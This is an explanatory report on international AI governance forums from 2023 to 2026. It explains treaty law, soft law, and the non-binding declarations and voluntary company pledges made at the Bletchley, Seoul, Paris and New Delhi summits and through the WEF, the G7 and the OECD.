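# Why international AI governance forums have produced few binding commitments

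## What makes a commitment binding?

Since 2023, governments, AI companies and campaigners have met repeatedly to discuss how to manage artificial intelligence. Governments have hosted AI summits at Bletchley Park in England (2023), Seoul (2024), Paris (2025) and New Delhi (2026). The World Economic Forum has held its own AI Governance Summit, and the G7, the OECD and the United Nations also work on AI. These meetings have produced declarations, principles, codes of conduct and company pledges, but very little law. *Do AI summits work?* (2026), a comment published by the London think tank Chatham House during the New Delhi summit, describes the results so far as "limited, non-binding, principles-based efforts" and a global AI treaty as "a distant dream". The main exception is a convention on AI from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states.

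A binding commitment is a promise that creates a legal duty, under international law for a state or under a country's domestic law for a company. Whether a promise is binding depends little on how solemn it sounds or on the rank of the people who sign it.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. The rules for making one are set out in the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which divides the process into stages that news reports often treat as one.

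First, representatives negotiate a text and adopt it, which only fixes the wording. By default, every state that helped draw up the text must consent to its adoption, but at an international conference two thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses a different rule. Many negotiations choose consensus, under which a text passes only if no participating state objects. This procedural choice gives each participant a veto.

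States then sign the treaty. Some treaties bind a state as soon as it signs. Others require ratification, in which a state formally confirms to the other states that it accepts the treaty as binding. For these treaties, signature only authenticates the text and expresses a willingness to continue the treaty-making process, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. Before ratifying, a government often needs approval at home, which in the United States can mean approval by the Senate. In the meantime, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, until it makes clear that it will not join.

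The last step is entry into force, on whatever terms the treaty sets. Suppose 50 states adopt a treaty on testing AI models, 40 sign it, and the text requires 20 ratifications. No state has a duty to test anything until the twentieth ratification, when the treaty enters into force only for the 20 states that have ratified it. Those states must then perform the treaty in good faith, and under Article 27 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties they cannot use their domestic law as an excuse for not doing so. The other 20 signatories still have only the duty not to undermine the treaty, and the 10 states that never signed have no duties under it.

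Even a binding treaty places its duties on states, so a treaty about AI models would usually bind the companies that build them only after each government had passed its own law.

### Why a declaration or a pledge does not

Whether an international document is legally binding depends on whether the states signing it intend it to be. Its title is weak evidence of their intention. The United Nations' *Treaty Reference Guide* explains that states often choose the word "declaration" to show that they are stating aspirations, and gives the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment as an example. But the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty. A communiqué, the statement that leaders issue at the end of a meeting, is normally non-binding, like the Rio Declaration.

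The International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, is working on how to establish whether the parties to an agreement intended it to be legally binding. Fife (2026), in *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, presented draft conclusions on behalf of the commission's drafting committee. Under these conclusions, a clause stating that the text is not legally binding is "normally sufficient" to settle the matter, which leaves room for exceptions when other provisions contradict the clause. If there is no clause either way, lawyers have to weigh all the available evidence, including the circumstances of adoption and how the participants behaved afterwards.

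Experts disagree about what to presume when an agreement does not specify whether it is binding. Political scientists and lawyers writing in 2000 assumed that significant agreements between states are binding unless the parties indicate otherwise. Fife reports that some members of the drafting committee did not want that inference drawn. Diplomats who want to avoid a binding commitment are therefore safer stating in the text that it is not binding.

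Only states and international organisations can make treaties, so a company pledge cannot be one, whatever its wording or the companies' intentions. This applies to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which AI companies signed at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Such a pledge can still acquire legal force through domestic law, for instance if a legislature copies its terms into a statute or a government writes them into a contract.

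### Obligation, precision and delegation

Sorting texts into binding and non-binding leaves a good deal out. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, proposed a finer measure with three dimensions, each a matter of degree:

- **Obligation** is the extent to which a rule legally binds an actor, so that others may judge its conduct by the rules and procedures of law.
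- **Precision** is how unambiguously the rule defines the conduct that it requires, authorises or forbids.
- **Delegation** is how far the parties have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, authority to interpret and apply the rule, to resolve disputes and possibly to make further rules.

A summit declaration might say, "We will work together to promote safe and trustworthy AI." If the signatories meant this as a political statement, it creates no legal obligation. It is also so imprecise that nobody could name an act that would breach it, and there is no third party to interpret it.

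A commitment can be precise without being legally binding. A non-binding declaration could include the sentence, "By 31 March each year, each participant will publish the results of its safety tests on every AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations." An outsider could check compliance against a calendar and a list of models, but a government that missed the deadline would have broken no law. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, is a famous real example. It was fairly precise about what the participating states expected of one another, but it also specified that the text could not be registered with the UN as a treaty.

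A commitment can also be legally binding but vague. Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges the parties "to pursue negotiations in good faith on effective measures" towards ending the nuclear arms race and towards disarmament, but it sets no deadline for the talks and no test of what makes a measure effective. Abbott and colleagues cite it among treaty provisions that leave states broad discretion, and they add that many such provisions are too general for anyone to meaningfully assess compliance. By contrast, the rule in the Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations that a mission's archives are inviolable "at any time and wherever they may be" leaves little to argue about.

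Vague rules are a bigger problem in international agreements than in domestic law. Domestic legislators can write a loose standard such as "due care" because courts will clarify it case by case. International courts and agencies are fewer and weaker, so governments mostly interpret for themselves the rules meant to restrain them. If an AI agreement calls for "safe" systems but doesn't specify who decides what is safe, each signatory judges its own compliance.

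Treaty drafters can also weaken an obligation while keeping it legally binding. Most arms control agreements contain a clause, copied from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, that lets a state withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The UN climate convention requires parties to act on emissions, but lets them take their own national priorities and circumstances into account.

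A more precise commitment does not always restrain behavior more. Abbott and colleagues give the example of drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 miles an hour less than usual. The vague instruction will slow them down, but a 55-mile-an-hour limit will not. The three dimensions measure the legal form of a promise, not how much it requires or whether anyone keeps it.

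### The case for soft law, and the case against

Scholars use the term "soft law" in two ways. In the wider sense, law is soft if it is weakened on any of the three dimensions, so Article VI would count as soft. This sense comes from "Hard and Soft Law in International Governance" (2000), by Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, and Shaffer and Pollack adopt it in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010). Many lawyers, however, reserve the term for texts that create no legal duty, meaning declarations, principles, codes and pledges that only state expectations. The narrower sense fits the AI forums better, because people are arguing about whether there is any legal duty at all.

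Abbott and Snidal treat soft law as a reasonable choice for states when a binding deal would be too hard to reach, for example because many parties are involved, the facts are uncertain or ratification at home looks doubtful. Soft law is faster, since a declaration can take effect on the day of the meeting. Its flexibility matters at least as much in a field where the best models change within months. A treaty that fixed a technical threshold might be out of date before enough states had ratified it. Soft law also admits participants that treaty law excludes, especially companies, and it requires smaller concessions from governments that guard their sovereignty.

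Defenders of nonbinding agreements also claim that states may promise more when they do not have to worry about enforcement. That is plausible, but when breaking a promise has few consequences, states can also make it without much intention of keeping it.

The main objection to non-binding commitments is that nobody has a legal remedy when a signatory breaks its word. If a state breaches a treaty, an injured state can claim reparation, use any dispute procedure that both have accepted, or take proportionate measures of its own, such as withdrawing an equivalent concession. Under a non-binding text, it can only complain and apply political pressure, so the promise is less credible. According to Shaffer and Pollack, one advantage of hard law is that states that renege face legal sanctions and greater damage to their reputation, which gives other states more reason to believe their promises.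 For a government deciding whether to hold back its own AI developers, that belief could matter more than any eventual compensation.

The objection has merit, but it is easy to overstate how much a treaty adds, because international law has no general police force. Abbott and colleagues leave open whether making an agreement binding makes a substantial difference in practice when no strong court or agency backs it. But they point out that states take great care over how they frame agreements, which suggests that governments believe the difference is real. Otherwise, it is hard to see why diplomats would bother with non-binding clauses.

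Shaffer and Pollack, following the legal scholar Kal Raustiala, also distinguish compliance with an agreement from its effectiveness in changing behavior. States will comply perfectly with a treaty that requires only what they already do, but the treaty will change nothing. A voluntary code that half its signatories follow may change quite a lot. Counting treaties or signatures on pledges is therefore a poor way to measure how well the world governs AI.

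Soft law sometimes hardens into binding law, as people who favour starting with it often expect, but it has no general tendency to do so. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was explicitly aspirational, and the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights later made much of its content binding. By contrast, the legal strength of the whaling regime has stayed roughly constant, and exchange-rate rules became looser when floating rates replaced fixed ones. Shaffer and Pollack warn that where powerful states disagree, some promote soft law to undermine binding rules they dislike.

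### Who can ask for binding rules

There is no single forum for AI governance. GPD (2023), a digital rights group, counted more than 50 active international initiatives in October of that year. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), a US think tank, expects the patchwork to last, with some bodies open only to states and others that include companies and civil society (non-profit groups, campaigners, unions and academics). The forums below matter most for binding rules. A forum's mandate is what its founders authorised it to do, including whether it may negotiate binding text.

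| Forum | Convener | Members | May companies sign? | How it adopts text | Mandate for binding rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summit series | Host government | Invited states | Yes, separate pledges | Each state chooses whether to endorse | No |
| WEF AI Governance Summit | World Economic Forum | Invited companies, officials, experts | They may join its initiatives | No text negotiated between states | No |
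| G7 | Rotating presidency | Seven states and the EU | No, but they may follow its AI code | Consensus | No |
| OECD | OECD Council | Mostly wealthy democracies | No | Consensus | Has the power; its AI principles are a recommendation |
| Council of Europe | Committee of Ministers | 46 European states | No | Ministers' committee, usually by consensus | Yes, used for its AI convention |
| UN General Assembly | United Nations | 193 states | No | Vote or consensus | Can open treaty talks; its resolutions recommend |
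| Autonomous weapons talks in Geneva | Parties to the 1980 conventional weapons convention | The same states | No | Consensus | Partly: may draft elements of an instrument, legal status left open |

A forum may produce nothing binding because its founders never asked it for binding rules, or because they did and the negotiators fell short. The G7 is a club of governments without a charter, and Abbott and colleagues rate it low on obligation, precision and delegation. Its members were not trying to write a treaty when they drew up its AI code, so the code should not be counted as a failed one. In the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, participants are negotiating a text that any one of them can block, so it makes sense to ask who objected and to what.

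Governments are still responsible for the lack of binding commitments, even where a forum has no mandate to make them. Many of the same states sit in several of these forums, and some of the forums could produce binding rules if their members wanted them. The OECD's founding convention allows its Council to take decisions that bind member states, but those states adopted their 2019 AI principles as a nonbinding recommendation.

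## What was agreed at Bletchley, Seoul, Paris and New Delhi?

All four AI summits so far have ended with a non-binding declaration, and AI companies added voluntary pledges at Seoul and New Delhi. The summit series has no charter or secretariat, so each host picks the theme and circulates its own draft declaration.

The declarations' endorsers and subject matter changed a good deal between 2023 and 2026. The table shows the endorsements for each declaration and the number of references to AI safety, as counted by Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026) in *For People, Planet, and Progress*, an essay collection from the think tank Carnegie India.

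| Summit | Endorsers of the main declaration | US | UK | China | References to AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | Yes | 15 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU | Yes | Yes | No | 14 |
| Paris, February 2025 | 57 or 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission | No | No | Yes | 6 |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0 |

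### Bletchley Park: agreement that there is a risk

Britain convened the first summit to "identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI", according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The countries agreed to the declaration on the first day of the two-day summit, so officials had presumably settled the wording beforehand.

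*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the UK government's official text, lists the countries represented, including the United States, China, India, Brazil and Saudi Arabia, but has no signatures. New Zealand joined in October 2024. Russia was the most notable absentee.

Much of the declaration describes the problem. The countries agreed that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through deliberate misuse or because people lose control of systems they do not fully understand. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology. Getting the United States and China to sign the same description of the danger was a diplomatic achievement, but the description doesn't require any country to act.

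The promises come in four sentences, in which the countries "resolve" to work together towards safe and trustworthy AI, intensify their cooperation on frontier risks, support an international network of scientific research, and keep a global dialogue going. "Resolve" is a fairly strong word in a political text, since it expresses an intention to act. But the promised actions are so vague that a government could attend the next meeting, do nothing else, and still truthfully say it had kept its word.

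The drafters also left themselves discretion wherever the text comes close to calling for action. The phrases "as appropriate" and "where appropriate" occur five times in total. For example, the countries will cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. They accept twice that policies may differ with "national circumstances and applicable legal frameworks". They also recognise that countries should consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation, which if anything points away from strict rules.

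The language on companies is even weaker. The countries "encourage all relevant actors" to be open about their plans for measuring and reducing harmful capabilities, and affirm that developers of unusually powerful systems have a "particularly strong responsibility" to keep them safe, including by testing them. They don't specify which tests, who should run them, or what should happen when a model fails.

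A smaller group went somewhat further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement that Britain issued as chair, covers ten countries (not including China), the EU and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Singh and colleagues describe the outcome as an agreement that states would test the next generation of models before their release. The statement's wording is more cautious. Its participants "recognised the importance of" bringing governments and developers together. Already in 2023, then, the more practical text had a narrower membership than the general one, which included China.

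### Seoul: the companies promise more than the governments

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Safety remained the core aim, but the hosts added innovation and inclusion, and the leaders' text has "safe, innovative and inclusive AI" in its official title.

The leaders who agreed to the Seoul Declaration came from Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU, the same group as in the Bletchley statement on testing. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the declaration and its annex. In the declaration, the leaders "affirm our common dedication to fostering international cooperation and dialogue" and call for more AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, and for a network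 to connect them.

The next day, ministers from a larger group, 27 countries and the EU, agreed to a separate statement. China was again missing. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, these countries "set the ambition of developing proposals" on severe risks from frontier models with companies, civil society and academics, for discussion before the next summit in France. The British government presented the work as a first step towards global standards. This ambition was far from a rule, but it was unusual for this series because the governments set themselves a task with a subject and a date.

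The most specific promises at Seoul came from companies, sixteen of which agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on the first day. According to a UK government press release, they included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu from China. By February 2025 the hosts had added more organisations to the official page, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

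Each company undertook to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on which model capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards, in time for the French summit. The commitments themselves have eight numbered points. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, preserves the text as it stood that September. In substance, the companies promise to:

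1. Assess the risks of their frontier models across the whole life of the model, including before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. Set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated, explain how they chose the thresholds, and monitor how close each model comes to them.
3. Explain how they will find and apply safeguards that keep risks below the thresholds, such as changing how the model behaves or protecting its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft.
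4. Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold. They will continue only if they judge that the remaining risk stays below it. In the extreme, if no safeguard can achieve this, they will not develop or deploy the model at all.
5. Keep investing in their ability to do all of this, and take account of new science and standards.
6. Assign roles, responsibilities and enough resources inside the company.
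7. Tell the public how they are carrying out these commitments, except where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should share more detail with trusted parties, including their home governments, as appropriate.
8. Explain how outsiders such as governments, academics and the public take part in assessing the risks, if they do.

The companies also affirmed a list of existing good practices, such as attacking their own models to find weaknesses and helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound.

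The fourth point is the closest any of the four summits has come to limiting AI development. Suppose a company's framework classes a model as an intolerable risk if it would substantially help an amateur produce a dangerous virus, and tests suggest that a new model would. The company adds filters and tests again. If the model still exceeds the threshold, and nothing else the company tries brings the risk down, the company has promised to stop.

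However, the company itself decides where the threshold lies, whether a model has crossed it and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under the commitments, it needs to seek input from home governments only "as appropriate", and it can revise its approach if it explains the change in public. On Abbott and colleagues' three dimensions, the pledge creates no legal obligation, delegates nothing to an outside judge and is fairly precise about procedure. Outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework by a given date, but they cannot show from the text that a threshold is too high, because the text does not define an intolerable risk.

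That arrangement may have been necessary to get sixteen competitors from several countries to agree within months of the first summit. It also made the ministers' unfinished work important, because common thresholds from governments would have given the companies' pledge some of the content it lacked.

### Paris: a broader statement, and two refusals

France hosted the summit in February 2025 and renamed it from a safety summit to an "AI Action Summit". Its agenda covered AI in the public interest, environmental sustainability and access to computing infrastructure. The summit produced the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet". Singh and colleagues count 57 endorsing states in one place and 58 in another, including China and India.

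In a short passage on the earlier safety work, the statement's signatories commend the summits at Bletchley and Seoul and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic drafting, "note" means acknowledging something without approving it or promising to act on it, and is weaker than "welcome" or "endorse". The companies' frameworks were due by this meeting, but the governments did not assess them in the statement. They also did not adopt any thresholds for severe risk, although the Seoul ministers had wanted proposals on the subject.

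The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit statement. The British government said it "did not provide clarity on global governance" and did not go far enough on AI and national security. The American objection has to be inferred from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. According to Singh and colleagues, he wanted the discussion to turn to AI's opportunities and warned that excessive European regulation could hold back innovation.

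The Paris statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign would not have legally bound them. The summit failed to get every major AI power to endorse a list of shared priorities, though it is sometimes treated as the moment when a global agreement on AI collapsed. The refusals show that governments attach some weight to texts with no legal force, since otherwise both countries could have signed the statement and ignored it.

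### New Delhi: almost everyone signs

The fourth summit, in February 2026, was the first in a developing country and by far the largest. India reported about 600,000 attendees, with delegations from more than 100 countries and 22 heads of state or government. It called the event the AI Impact Summit and organised it around three themes (people, planet and progress) and seven working groups on subjects from workforce skills to energy use. The government wanted to shift discussion from how companies build the most powerful models to how farmers, hospitals, schools and courts could use AI.

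India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has published the final declaration with its list of 92 endorsers: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development. Many accounts, including the one by Singh and colleagues, incorrectly give the total as 92 countries. The endorsers include the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, as well as China, Russia, Ukraine, Israel and Iran. Of the 28 countries at Bletchley, only Nigeria and Türkiye are missing.

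These governments committed themselves to very little. The word "voluntary" occurs ten times in a declaration of about two pages, and "non-binding" three times. For the most part, the governments "take note of" voluntary projects and guidance: a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful AI uses that other countries might copy, a network of scientific institutions and several sets of guidance. The disclaimers apply to these projects and guidelines rather than to the declaration as a whole, but the rest of the declaration also contains little that could bind the governments. Its firmest sentence is that the participants "remain committed to advancing our shared aspirations".

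The New Delhi declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". At Bletchley in 2023, governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of the potential risks and of how to address them was "especially urgent". In New Delhi they observed that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects remains important". The remedies in the same sentence are industry-led voluntary measures, technical solutions and "appropriate policy frameworks that enable innovation". According to Singh and colleagues, the working group on safe and trusted AI proposed an "AI Safety Commons", a shared store of testing tools. The declaration has a "Trusted AI Commons", which seems to be the same project under a new name.

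The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials circulated to EU member states on 10 February, is nearly identical to the final version and already has "voluntary and non-binding" in the same places. The wording therefore did not come from last-minute bargaining among leaders. Somebody may have asked for stronger language earlier, but the draft contained none nine days before the endorsement.

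The United States signed this time even though its general position had not softened. In its own statement at the summit, the American delegation strongly disagreed with any mechanism for the global governance of AI. It probably signed because the declaration contained nothing it objected to. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with what it said in Paris a year earlier. The New Delhi text has only one short section on security and doesn't explain how global governance should work, so both of the reasons Britain gave then seem to apply to it too.

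### The New Delhi company pledges

Thirteen companies signed the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. TelecomLive's *'New Delhi Frontier AI' pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence* names Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta alongside the Indian developers Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI. Several of these companies had also signed commitments at Seoul, but on a different subject.

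The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments contain two pledges. IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* reports that under the first, companies will analyse how people use their systems and publish anonymised, aggregated findings, which should help governments understand the effects on jobs, skills and productivity. Under the second, companies will strengthen the testing of their models in different languages and cultural settings, especially those that current tests cover poorly. Neither pledge sets a threshold or describes circumstances in which a company would hold back a model.

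The language pledge is useful. A model that works well in English and badly in Hausa or Santali may give bad medical advice to the people with the fewest alternatives, and its developer may never find out. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) calls the pledge the first of its kind and the product of years of research and advocacy, but acknowledges that it is nonbinding. It addresses a different problem from the Seoul companies' pledge, which still stands.

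Investment took up much of the public attention at New Delhi. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) gave the $200 billion in investment pledges as much prominence as the declaration. Two Indian conglomerates alone promised slightly more than that. Reliance announced $110 billion over seven years, and Adani announced $100 billion by 2035 for data centres running on renewable power. The Bletchley summit had not been designed to include anything comparable. The host of a summit on AI adoption has good reason to court the companies that would pay for that adoption, which makes the summit an awkward place to discuss restraining them.

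### Did the summits lose their purpose?

Many people who care about frontier risk think the summits drifted from their original purpose. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity and asked for more urgency. The texts support much of the complaint. In Seoul, ministers planned to work with companies to define the thresholds at which a model's risks become severe. The next host had other priorities, and there was no secretariat to continue the work and no treaty clause to bring it back to later summits. By 2026 the governments' declaration no longer mentioned the danger that had prompted the first summit. Models became much more capable over the same two years, which made the missing thresholds more necessary.

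Defenders of the New Delhi summit say it widened AI diplomacy. Singh and colleagues argue that the early summits reflected the concerns of the few countries where the leading developers are based. Most governments face other questions first, such as whether they can get computing power and whether AI will work in their languages. Rules written only by the leading countries may lock in their lead. On this view, New Delhi established that access and development belong at the centre of AI diplomacy, and 90 countries agreed. Only ten countries backed the leaders' text at Seoul, and neither China nor India was among them, so the defenders have a fair point.

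Their argument is stronger on participation than on commitment. Governments can easily endorse a text that requires nothing of them, and the fact that both Iran and Israel endorsed this one is some evidence of how little it requires. Keeping 90 governments meeting could still be useful if a later host used the meetings to negotiate something firmer, but so far no host has tried.

The critics' account also has a gap, because the drift away from safety does not explain the lack of binding rules. The early summits produced clearer language about danger and, at Seoul, a serious company pledge, but the Bletchley declaration created no more legal duties than the New Delhi one. The series lost its focus on severe risks when the agenda shifted, but the shift did not prevent a binding agreement, because none was under discussion.

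A November 2026 meeting outside the series suggests that there may be a trade-off between how many parties endorse a text and what it contains. President Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 political leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The resulting *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) returns to frontier risk, including the loss of control over AI systems, and cites the Seoul commitments as part of its groundwork. Its signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public store of evaluation results and better reporting of serious incidents. Developers also "commit to implement fail-safe mechanisms" that can shut down their models, even during training and internal use.

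The Paris Call uses the verb "commit", which is stronger than any verb governments used about frontier models in New Delhi, though some of its commitments are loosely worded. Developers will support independent evaluation of their models "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements", which a company could read as permission to carry on as before. The text has no common risk thresholds, and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacks teeth (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

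Far fewer governments signed. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states as signatories, including France, Britain, Canada and Japan, and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc counted six states and ten companies. Neither count includes the United States or China, although the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussion. Google and Meta did not sign either. Britain signed this narrower declaration after turning down the broad Paris statement of 2025, which is consistent with its earlier complaint that the 2025 text was too weak on security.

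### No binding text so far, and none planned for Geneva

No published draft or official account shows any of the four hosts proposing a legally binding text. At Bletchley, the countries went no further than noting that cooperation on "common principles and codes of conduct" might be relevant. During the Seoul summit, a reporter asked the British technology ministry when it would push for mandatory commitments from AI companies, amid reports that some developers had still not given British testers access to models before release. The ministry replied that the agreements "speak for themselves" and called the voluntary commitments "a historic first", according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. France sought endorsements for a statement of priorities, and India's draft included the word "voluntary".

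The fifth summit will take place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust". The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives Switzerland's two priorities as AI's contribution to prosperity and its "trustworthy, responsible and safe use", which puts the word "safe" back in a host's official plans. Preparatory events and consultations are planned for the months before the summit and will be open to governments, companies, researchers and civil society.

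Nothing in the plans for the 2027 Geneva summit points to a treaty. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives the aim as "to develop partnerships, initiatives and joint approaches" that last beyond the event. Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, said in July 2026 that Switzerland would press for developing countries to take part and for closer links between rule-making, science and practical use, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). *From New Delhi to Geneva*, a statement by the Swiss ambassador Thomas Schneider, promises to build on the outcomes of all four earlier summits. Those outcomes include the Seoul thresholds and a declaration that never mentions risk, so the promise leaves most of the choices open.

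Singh and colleagues see little interest among the leading AI countries in a global watchdog like those for nuclear energy and chemical weapons. They suggest that Switzerland instead start talks on a shared scientific institution, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, which could audit AI models for countries that cannot afford to do it themselves. The Federal Council has since chosen Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit, but it has not announced any plan for such an institution.

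In his column *Der Genfer KI-Gipfel muss Resultate bringen* (Andrey, 2026), the Swiss member of parliament Gerhard Andrey warned in late November that the Geneva AI summit must not end with just a nice group photo. If it does, the next chance for results within the series will come in 2028, when the United Arab Emirates is due to host, according to Swissinfo.

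## What can the World Economic Forum, the G7 and the OECD commit anyone to?

Unlike the AI summit series, the World Economic Forum and the OECD have permanent staffs, and the G7 uses the OECD's. These staffs have kept AI projects going from year to year, but none of the three bodies has produced a binding commitment on AI.

### The World Economic Forum's summit

The World Economic Forum, which runs the annual meeting at Davos, held its AI Governance Summit in San Francisco from 13 to 15 November 2023, less than two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit. On the event's page, *AI Governance Summit* (2023), the Forum promised "the formulation of concrete action plans".

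More than 200 participants from governments, companies, universities and civil society called for "a robust international AI governance framework", according to the World Economic Forum's press release *Global Leaders Advance Responsible AI Development at Governance Summit* (2023). Of the release's four takeaways, one concerns the dispute over open-source models, two concern access to data and computing power in poorer countries, and one concerns "adaptive regulations", common standards and further discussion. The release contains no action plan, and it names no body that would write the framework, no deadline, and no government that had offered to negotiate.

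A participant's account, Brookings' *The future of the world is intelligent* (2023), mentions "specific commitments" but doesn't list any. It also describes a discussion that favoured addressing specific users, places and problems over a "broad macro-governance model". Two hundred people can easily endorse an international framework when nobody has to draft it, but the call for one is hard to reconcile with that discussion unless participants meant different things by "framework".

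The World Economic Forum could not have drafted a binding agreement for governments, because it is a Swiss non-profit foundation with no member states. Its partners are mostly large companies, and its *Annual Report 2025–2026* (2026) gives a record total of 973. The Swiss government recognised the Forum as an "other international body" in December 2014, and the two signed an agreement on its status the next month. The Swiss Federal Department of Foreign Affairs' *Agreement signed with the WEF* (2015) lists easier staff recruitment as one of the benefits to the Forum.

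The World Economic Forum (2015) announced that the same agreement confirmed its role as an "International Institution for Public-Private Cooperation". However, the Swiss government did not classify the Forum as an "international institution" under the Swiss Confederation's *Host State Act* (2007), where the term is a separate category for bodies that resemble intergovernmental organisations and perform functions of a governmental nature.

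A minister who speaks on a panel in San Francisco has not consented to anything on the state's behalf. Governments could sign a treaty at a Forum meeting, but it would bind them because they consented to it, not because the Forum hosted the meeting. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a proposal for a global AI regulator, concluded that the Forum's technology centre could not become that regulator because it is a non-governmental organisation. The proposal still treated the centre as a major influence that any global arrangement would have to take into account.

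### From the Presidio Recommendations to the AI Global Alliance

The Forum's work should therefore be judged by its influence. That work began in April 2023, some months before the summit, when more than 100 people met at the Presidio in San Francisco. They agreed on 30 recommendations, which the Forum published as *The Presidio Recommendations on Responsible Generative AI* (2023). The contributors included staff of Google, Microsoft, Meta and Apple, and officials from the United States, Singapore, Denmark and Brazil.

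Most of the recommendations are general advice, such as using precise terminology and recruiting diverse teams of testers. Recommendation 13 goes much further, calling for a step-by-step review of AI models before and after release, similar to clinical trials, with "an independent auditor or international agency" overseeing it. It adds that a certification or licensing system "could be used". Only a legislature can make a licence compulsory, so this recommendation depends on governments adopting it. Recommendation 21, which is addressed to governments, is much weaker, stating that policymakers "should consider devoting efforts towards" a global governance initiative.

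In June 2023 the Forum launched the AI Governance Alliance to build on the recommendations. The alliance's main goal was to "formulate and implement practical recommendations", according to the announcement (World Economic Forum, 2023), in which senior executives of Microsoft, Google, Meta and IBM welcomed it. A year later it had more than 350 members from over 280 organisations, according to *Shaping the future of artificial intelligence*, an article by Cathy Li, the Forum's head of AI. The Forum's *Annual Report 2024-2025* (World Economic Forum, 2025) gives 644 members from 500 organisations.

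The Forum has since renamed it the AI Global Alliance, dropping the word "governance". The World Economic Forum's *About the AI Global Alliance* puts current membership at 603, from more than 500 organisations. The alliance's output consists of meetings and publications. It published three briefing papers in January 2024. The first, the World Economic Forum's *Presidio AI Framework* (2024), was written with IBM Consulting. Later reports covered regulation, AI agents, energy use and national competitiveness, and the two from June 2026 are about AI opportunities in Asia and how to run an "AI-first" business. No title on the Forum's list refers to licensing or an international agency. The list also doesn't include the "Global AI Governance Sandbox", a scheme for testing governance frameworks that one of the alliance's working groups proposed in 2024.

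The subject changed along with the name. Most of the workstreams the World Economic Forum now lists are about helping companies and countries adopt AI. Two deal directly with governance, one on advanced AI systems and the other on putting governance principles into practice.

There is no known example of a government or company changing a rule because of the summit, the Presidio Recommendations or the alliance. In its 2024–25 annual report, the Forum credits another of its alliances, on trade, with advancing customs reforms in more than 25 countries and names five of them. It attributes no reforms to the AI alliance, reporting instead that members met, officials and regulators took part, and the group "produced influential reports and frameworks". Officials may borrow ideas from Forum reports without giving credit, and that influence would be hard to trace.

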